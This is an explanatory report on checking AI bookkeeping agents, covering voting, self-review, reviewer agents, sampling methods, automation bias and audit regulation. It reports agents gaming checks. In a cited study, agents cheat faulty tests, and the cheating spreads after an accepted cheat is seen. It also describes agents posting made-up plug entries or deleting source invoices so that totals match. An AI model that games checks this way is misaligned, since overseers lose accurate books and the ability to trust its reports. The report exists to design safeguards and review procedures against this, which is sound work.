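*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. The most common answer to a question was right 48 percent of the time, rising to only 52 percent when at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones make fewer errors, but agreement between runs still measures a model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

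Taking a majority vote has the same weakness. If each of three counters errs on a share p of yes-or-no records and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

3p² − 2p³

of them, or 0.7 percent when p is 5 percent. If half of each counter's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong on about 2.7 percent. More counters would bring this closer to 2.5 percent but never below it.

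A vote can do worse than one good model. In the Colombian test, a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have solved those. Correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half as many joint failures, so even a measured correlation can understate the risk that a large group fails together.

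Voting works much better when each step is small and has one clear answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system voted on every move and threw out badly formatted replies, which helped reduce correlated errors. Voting can also help with programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a vote among three agent-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

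A bookkeeper should therefore use second counts to find records that need attention, not to decide which answer is right. If two of three runs put a dinner under client entertainment and the third does not, the bookkeeper should check the receipt.

### When an agent checks its own work

Asking a model to review its own answer helps most when the model has something definite to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports the most consistent gains on tasks whose requirements are easy to verify. For example, an agent can check that its entries cite 250 different invoices. If it only rereads its reasoning for treating a repair as an expense, it is likely to find that reasoning convincing again.

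*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error in someone else's text but left the same error in their own. They corrected more of their own errors when forced to continue with a word such as "However", so they had the ability but often didn't use it.

The opposite failure is to reject good work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad math problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. After each rejection, Gemini could revise its answer once:

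| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini found the most errors in its own work, mainly because it rejected so many answers, including 18 correct ones. It then gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. The six-point gain from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two better reviewers. Using the weakest reviewer doubled the cost without changing anything.

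### Agents that review other agents

A separate reviewer usually works better than self-review. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. On one test, having the agent recheck its work when it tried to finish raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Having a separate, cheap model review the work in a fresh context raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and generally cost less.

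This reviewer could run the finished program and sometimes tried cases the agent had overlooked. In one example, it found that a negative result broke the required file format. A ledger reviewer should likewise have the invoices and be able to run queries, because the agent's explanation alone gives it little to test.

When checking work, starting a new session may matter less than having new evidence. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. A review in a new session found them more accurately than a second review in the original session, but its advantage over a single review in the original session was small enough to be due to chance.

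Reviewers can also notice a problem and give it too little weight. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) put five wrong numbers into research papers. AI reviewers quoted wrong numbers in more than nine of ten reviews but lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. A program that recalculated each number from the raw data led the writing agents to remove every planted error when it ran automatically after every edit. When the main writing agent could choose whether to run it, as many errors remained as with no check.

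Rejecting bad work may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When the shared record held only honest work, 4 percent of agents cheated. After the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always marked as rejected.

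Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one setup, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates for bookkeeping are unknown.

Similarly, if one agent closes a gap with a plug and the automatic check accepts it, an agent that reads the ledger next month may take plugs as the approved method. A company can reduce this risk by reversing such entries as soon as it finds them and keeping rejected work out of the files that other agents read. Agents that check one another should also work separately and submit their results before they see anyone else's.

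### Which checks should block a posting

A failed check should block a posting if correct work always passes it. Otherwise, it should only raise a query, or the bookkeeper will soon override blocks out of habit. Panda's 30-rule program would be useless for blocking postings because it flagged every sound set of accounts.

For the batch of 250 invoices, this gives the following:

| Failed check | Response | Reason |
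|---|---|---|
| Debits and credits differ | Block | A correct entry always balances |
| The count, amount or hash total differs from the control total | Block | A complete and correct batch always matches |
| An entry cites an invoice that is not in the batch | Block | Every entry in this batch needs an invoice |
| The supplier and invoice number are already in the ledger | Query | A supplier may have reused a number |
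| The bank statement has no matching payment | Query | The payment may not have cleared yet |
| Two runs or two models disagree | Query | At least one is wrong, but it is unclear which |
| A reviewing agent objects | Query | Reviewers reject some correct work |

An invoice can be posted even if its bank payment is missing, but the monthly close should wait until every difference is explained. If a check can't run because evidence is missing, the software should raise a query instead of counting the check as passed. It should also hold a batch that is $420 short of its control total, however many models agree on the batch.

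Nguyen and Bagci found that blocking edits worked no better than telling the agent about the error, but their program gave the agent the correct number. A control total shows only the size of the gap, which is all an agent needs to post a plug (a made-up entry that makes the totals match). The ledger feedback that Tumpati and colleagues tested carried a similar risk. The software should therefore compare the invoice numbers in the batch with those in the ledger and list the missing and extra ones.

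### Keeping the control total out of the agent's reach

A control total is useful only if the agent can't change it or the records behind it. Suppose the agent leaves a $420 invoice out of the ledger and then deletes it from the source folder. If the program recalculates the total from that folder, the ledger will match it despite the missing invoice. The agent may do this without intending to cheat, for example if it mistakes the invoice for a duplicate.

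Knowing how a check works may also lead an agent to try to pass it instead of doing the job. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Among 68 team agents that had an empty shared record and were not told this, four cheated.

Nguyen and Bagci's program copies the raw data before the agent starts and accepts a number only if it follows from files that have not changed since. A company can do the same with its invoices. It should take the control total from that copy and store both the copy and the checking program where the agent's login has no write permission. The agent should also not be able to approve its own exceptions. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting system, uses access rights to prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction.

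## What a human reviewer should check

Automatic checks rarely show that an entry is in the wrong account, and a second model often repeats the first one's mistakes, so a person still has to review an agent's books. That person can't read everything. Suppose an agent has posted 10,000 entries for a wholesaler in June, and the bookkeeper has a few days to review them.

### Six checks, in order

1. Make sure nothing is missing. The bookkeeper compares the number and total of the entries with control totals that the agent could not change, and confirms that June's opening balances equal May's closing ones. Numbered documents should have no gaps. If the wholesaler issued sales invoices 4001 to 4650, the ledger should contain 650 of them. This check comes first because nobody can find a mistake in an entry that isn't there.

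2. Look at the period boundaries. Suppose $18,000 of goods arrived on June 29 and the supplier dated its invoice July 3. An agent that goes by the invoice date will leave the goods and the debt out of June's accounts, and the ledger will still balance. The bookkeeper should compare the delivery notes from the last days of June and the first days of July with the month in which the agent recorded them.

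3. Go through the unmatched items one by one, however small the net difference is. Age matters too. A payment that has not reached the bank after two days is probably on its way, but after two months something has gone wrong.

4. Look for adjustments that force totals to agree. If the books were first $270 away from the bank statement and later matched it, the bookkeeper should find the entry that closed the gap and the document behind it. An old bookkeeping rule can help to find the real cause. Swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a $270 gap may come from a payment of $1,960 that the agent entered as $1,690.

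5. Read the entries that depend on judgement or permission, such as write-offs, accruals, refunds and payments to new suppliers. The bookkeeper should look at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation, and check that whoever gave permission had the authority to do so. In APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 accepted a program director's report when only the donor could release the money.

6. Check a random sample of all the entries. This comes last because it should measure the ledger that the company will use. A sample from before the corrections would describe a ledger that no longer exists.

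### Testing in both directions

Auditors can start from a ledger entry and look for its document, which they call vouching, or start from a document and look for its entry, which they call tracing. Each method finds errors that the other can't.

Suppose the wholesaler has 10,100 documents for June and the agent posted all but 100 of them. The bookkeeper could compare every ledger entry with its document and find nothing wrong, because the missing documents have no entries. If the bookkeeper instead draws 300 documents at random and looks for their entries, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission. Vouching, which starts from the entries, is still needed to catch invented ones, because a search that starts from real invoices won't turn up an entry for an invoice that never existed.

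Tracing is more useful for debts and costs, where the greater danger is usually a missing entry, and vouching is more useful for assets and revenue, where the greater danger is usually an entry for something that isn't real.

A reviewer tracing documents to the ledger should get them from somewhere other than the agent's folder. If a supplier's invoice went to the wrong email address, it will be missing from both the folder and the ledger, but it should be on the supplier's monthly statement. Vouching entries back to documents is slow if the agent cites the wrong ones, as Gemini 3 Flash did for about half of its otherwise correct entries in FinBalance.

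### What a clean sample proves

The 3/n rule for log lines also applies to ledger entries. If the bookkeeper checks 300 random entries and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In a ledger of 10,000 entries, that could still mean up to about 100 wrong entries.

Each error in the sample raises the limit:

| Wrong entries among 300 | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit in 10,000 entries |
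|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 210 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 260 |

A sample can't show that a ledger is exactly right. If only one of 10,000 entries is wrong, a reviewer would have to check 9,500 of them at random to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

An error in the sample can help the bookkeeper find others. If the agent swapped the day and month on one supplier's invoice, the bookkeeper can filter the ledger for that supplier and check all its invoices.

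### Sampling in proportion to value

A simple random sample is as likely to include a $20 entry as a $20,000 entry. Suppose the wholesaler's 10,000 entries total $2 million, and 50 of them are for $20,000 each. Those 50 make up half the value, but a random sample of 200 entries would include only one of them on average.

Auditors can instead give each dollar an equal chance of selection. They line up all the entries, pick a random starting point within the first $10,000, select every 10,000th dollar from there, and check the entry each selected dollar belongs to. This selects 200 dollars. Every $20,000 entry contains two of them, so the sample includes all 50 large entries. The other 100 dollars fall in about 100 smaller entries, so there are about 150 entries to check.

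If V is the total value and all n selected dollars belong to correct entries, the upper limit on the total overstatement is about

3V/n

at 95 percent confidence. Here that is 3 × $2,000,000/200, or $30,000. The formula assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its recorded amount.

This method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent recorded a $4,000 bill as $40, the chance of selecting it is only 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent, and a bill that the agent left out can't be selected. The bookkeeper needs tracing to find these errors. A simple random sample is better at finding small, frequent errors, so it makes sense to use both kinds of sample.

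### Why the agent can't choose the sample

These calculations require a random sample. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 entries are wrong because their receipts were hard to read. If the bookkeeper asks the agent for 300 typical entries, it may pick ones with clear receipts, even if it isn't trying to hide anything, and all 300 will be correct. The bookkeeper would get the same result if 2,000 entries were wrong, so they can't use it to estimate the error rate.

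The bookkeeper should lock the ledger, then draw the sample with a random number generator that the agent can't influence. Election officials likewise lock the reported result before an audit.

An agent can still suggest extra entries to check. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, describes an example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). A language model reads all of a client's contracts and looks for signs that revenue may be wrong, such as refund terms or contingent payments. A program turns these signs into a risk score, and auditors test every contract above a set score.

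Reviewing the contracts a tool selects as risky can find more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size. But a clean result is only as reliable as the tool's ability to recognize risky contracts, which the audit firm has to test beforehand. The guidance also tells auditors to stay alert for signs of risk in the contracts the tool did not select.

### How many errors reviewers miss

The sampling formulas assume that the reviewer notices every error in the sample, but people miss some. Researchers measure how many by planting a known number of errors, because the auditor of a real spreadsheet doesn't know how many it contains (Powell, 2008). In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63 percent of the errors.

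If the bookkeeper also notices only 63 percent of errors, a clean sample of 300 is worth about 189 perfectly checked entries. The upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 percent to

3/(0.63 × 300) ≈ 1.6 percent

or 160 wrong entries in 10,000. Comparing an amount with an invoice is easier than finding a bad formula, so the real limit for simple entries is probably lower.

People also make many errors, so a ledger kept by a person instead of an agent would not be error-free either. Panko's *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) combines experiments in which about 1,000 people built spreadsheets from written problems. Fifty-one percent of the spreadsheets contained an error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

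#### Trusting the machine too much

Reviewers may also check less carefully because the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a test, and sometimes passed every test despite containing a defect. People readily noticed the failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. A ledger entry that balances but is in the wrong account is a similar error.

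Automation bias is excessive trust in automated output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants gave their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. Members of the public changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook something the AI has left out, which matters more when checking a ledger.

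The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if this took extra work. Review software should therefore make rejecting an entry as easy as approving it.

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful.

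Reviewers may also miss more errors when a company calls its AI agent an employee. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed work supposedly done by an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The label made little difference for most managers. But among the about 23 percent whose employers list AI agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label reduced error detection by about 16 percent. An effect in this subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect across all the managers would be.

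### Accountants who work with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants in their normal work. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used AI software that suggests a category for each transaction, with a confidence score.

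*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper, reports that accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Heavy users spent about 3.5 hours less a week on data entry and more time on clients and quality checks. They also sorted transactions into 12 percent more ledger accounts.

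These figures don't show how many entries were wrong. A ledger with more accounts is more detailed, but the details may be incorrect. Choi and Xie also acknowledge in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), that the firms had chosen to use AI. Such firms may have been better run to begin with. To address this, Choi and Xie ran a small pilot experiment that randomly assigned accountants to work with or without AI. Those with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately, which is stronger evidence of a real benefit, at least for this task.

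Review was weakest for uncertain transactions, where accountants still tended to follow the AI's suggestions. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the confidence score was low, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. More experienced accountants also used AI more for categorizing transactions and less for accruals.

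A company should give entries that require judgement to its most experienced reviewer, and it can't assume that a warning beside an entry will make someone check it. The study covers software from 2024 and 2025 that made suggestions to an accountant. An agent that posts entries itself gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

### Does review cancel the time saved?

Checking all 10,000 entries at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work, so the wholesaler might as well do the bookkeeping by hand.

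A reviewer can choose which entries to check by their value and risk. Software can compare every entry with the control totals and bank records, leaving the exceptions for the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper spends five minutes on each of 40 unmatched items and 50 judgement entries, and two minutes on each of the 450 entries in the two samples, the review takes about 22 hours, or 7 percent of the time for a full review.

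This works less well when the reviewer has to repeat the agent's work to check it. In another of the FRC's examples, an AI tool summarizes the minutes of board meetings, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The tool may help the auditor notice something, but it saves little reading. In the contract example, the auditor does not check how the tool classified each contract, because the firm has tested the tool thoroughly and other audit work also covers revenue.

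Selective review also leaves more small errors in the books. A $12 overcharge may never appear in a sample, although it matters to the customer. If a company needs every entry to be right and only a person can judge whether it is, an agent will save the company little time.

The amount of review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work but only 29.6 percent of the second's. The second system was probably better at identifying the cases that needed a person. Before buying an agent, a company should measure how much of its work people would have to review to reach the reliability the company needs. For a ledger, 76 percent would be far too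 low.

### What regulators ask of auditors

Regulators write these rules and guides for audit firms, but much of the advice also suits a company that reviews its own agent.

According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had issued guidance on generative and agentic AI when the FRC published its own in March 2026. The guidance recommends reducing risk through the design of the tool, testing before use, staff training and human review. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognize a mistake, and should check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the client. For some work, they should form their own view to compare with the tool's output. The guidance leaves minimum accuracy and sample size to the firm's judgement, and suggests that firms consider retesting a tool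 after an update that materially changes its performance.

In the United States, the PCAOB is still working out how to update its standards for AI. It has asked for public comments on the question, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. Its 2024 amendments on computer-assisted analysis do not deal specifically with AI, or with how firms decide whether a tool is suitable, according to the Federal Register (2024). Firms make that decision through their quality control systems. The PCAOB's new standard for those systems, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026).

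The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries use. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three of them, covering audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. Comments close on December 15, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. In its work plan (2026), the board aims to issue final versions in the last quarter of 2027.

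The IAASB is also publishing four guides to AI tools. The guides explain existing requirements without adding new ones. Its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* lists the first as available. The guide on using and overseeing tools during an audit is due in April or May 2027.

Companies that use agents should expect questions from their auditors. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid on AI in accounting and auditing. It advises auditors to find out early how much a client relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

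### Permissions, reversals and logs

Review is easier if the agent can do only limited damage before anyone looks. The FRC suggests fixed rules for what an AI system may do and when it needs a person's permission. For the wholesaler, they might look like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read documents and draft entries | The agent |
| Post an entry under $1,000 that matches an invoice | The agent, up to a daily total |
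| Post a write-off, an accrual or an entry without an invoice | A person, before posting |
| Pay a supplier or change its bank details | A person, before the payment or change |
| Delete an entry, reopen a closed month or change a control total | The agent has no access |

The daily total is necessary because 50 entries of $999 would each pass the $1,000 limit but add up to $49,950. The accounting software should enforce these rules through the agent's login, because the agent may ignore or misread an instruction in its prompt.

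The agent should correct mistakes with new entries and leave the old ones in place. Suppose it records a $2,400 repair as equipment, debiting Equipment and crediting Cash. It then posts the opposite entry, debiting Cash and crediting Equipment, and a new one that debits Repairs Expense and credits Cash. All three remain in the ledger, so the bookkeeper can see the mistake and look for others like it. If every entry carries the number of the run that produced it, the bookkeeper can reverse a whole faulty run at once.

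Reversing an entry corrects the ledger but can't bring back money sent to the wrong bank account, or recall a tax return or an email to a customer. A person therefore has to approve such actions in advance. The agent should ask for few of these approvals and show the invoice beside the entry each time. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described approving an agent's commands without reading them.

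Finally, the harness or the accounting software should keep a log that the agent can't edit. It should record the time of each action, the model and instructions in use, the files the agent opened, the values before and after each change, and who approved the change. The log helps with several of the six checks. If a bank comparison failed at first and passed an hour later, the bookkeeper can use the log to find the entry that closed the gap. If the log shows that the agent opened June statements for only three of the wholesaler's four bank accounts, the bookkeeper should start with the fourth.
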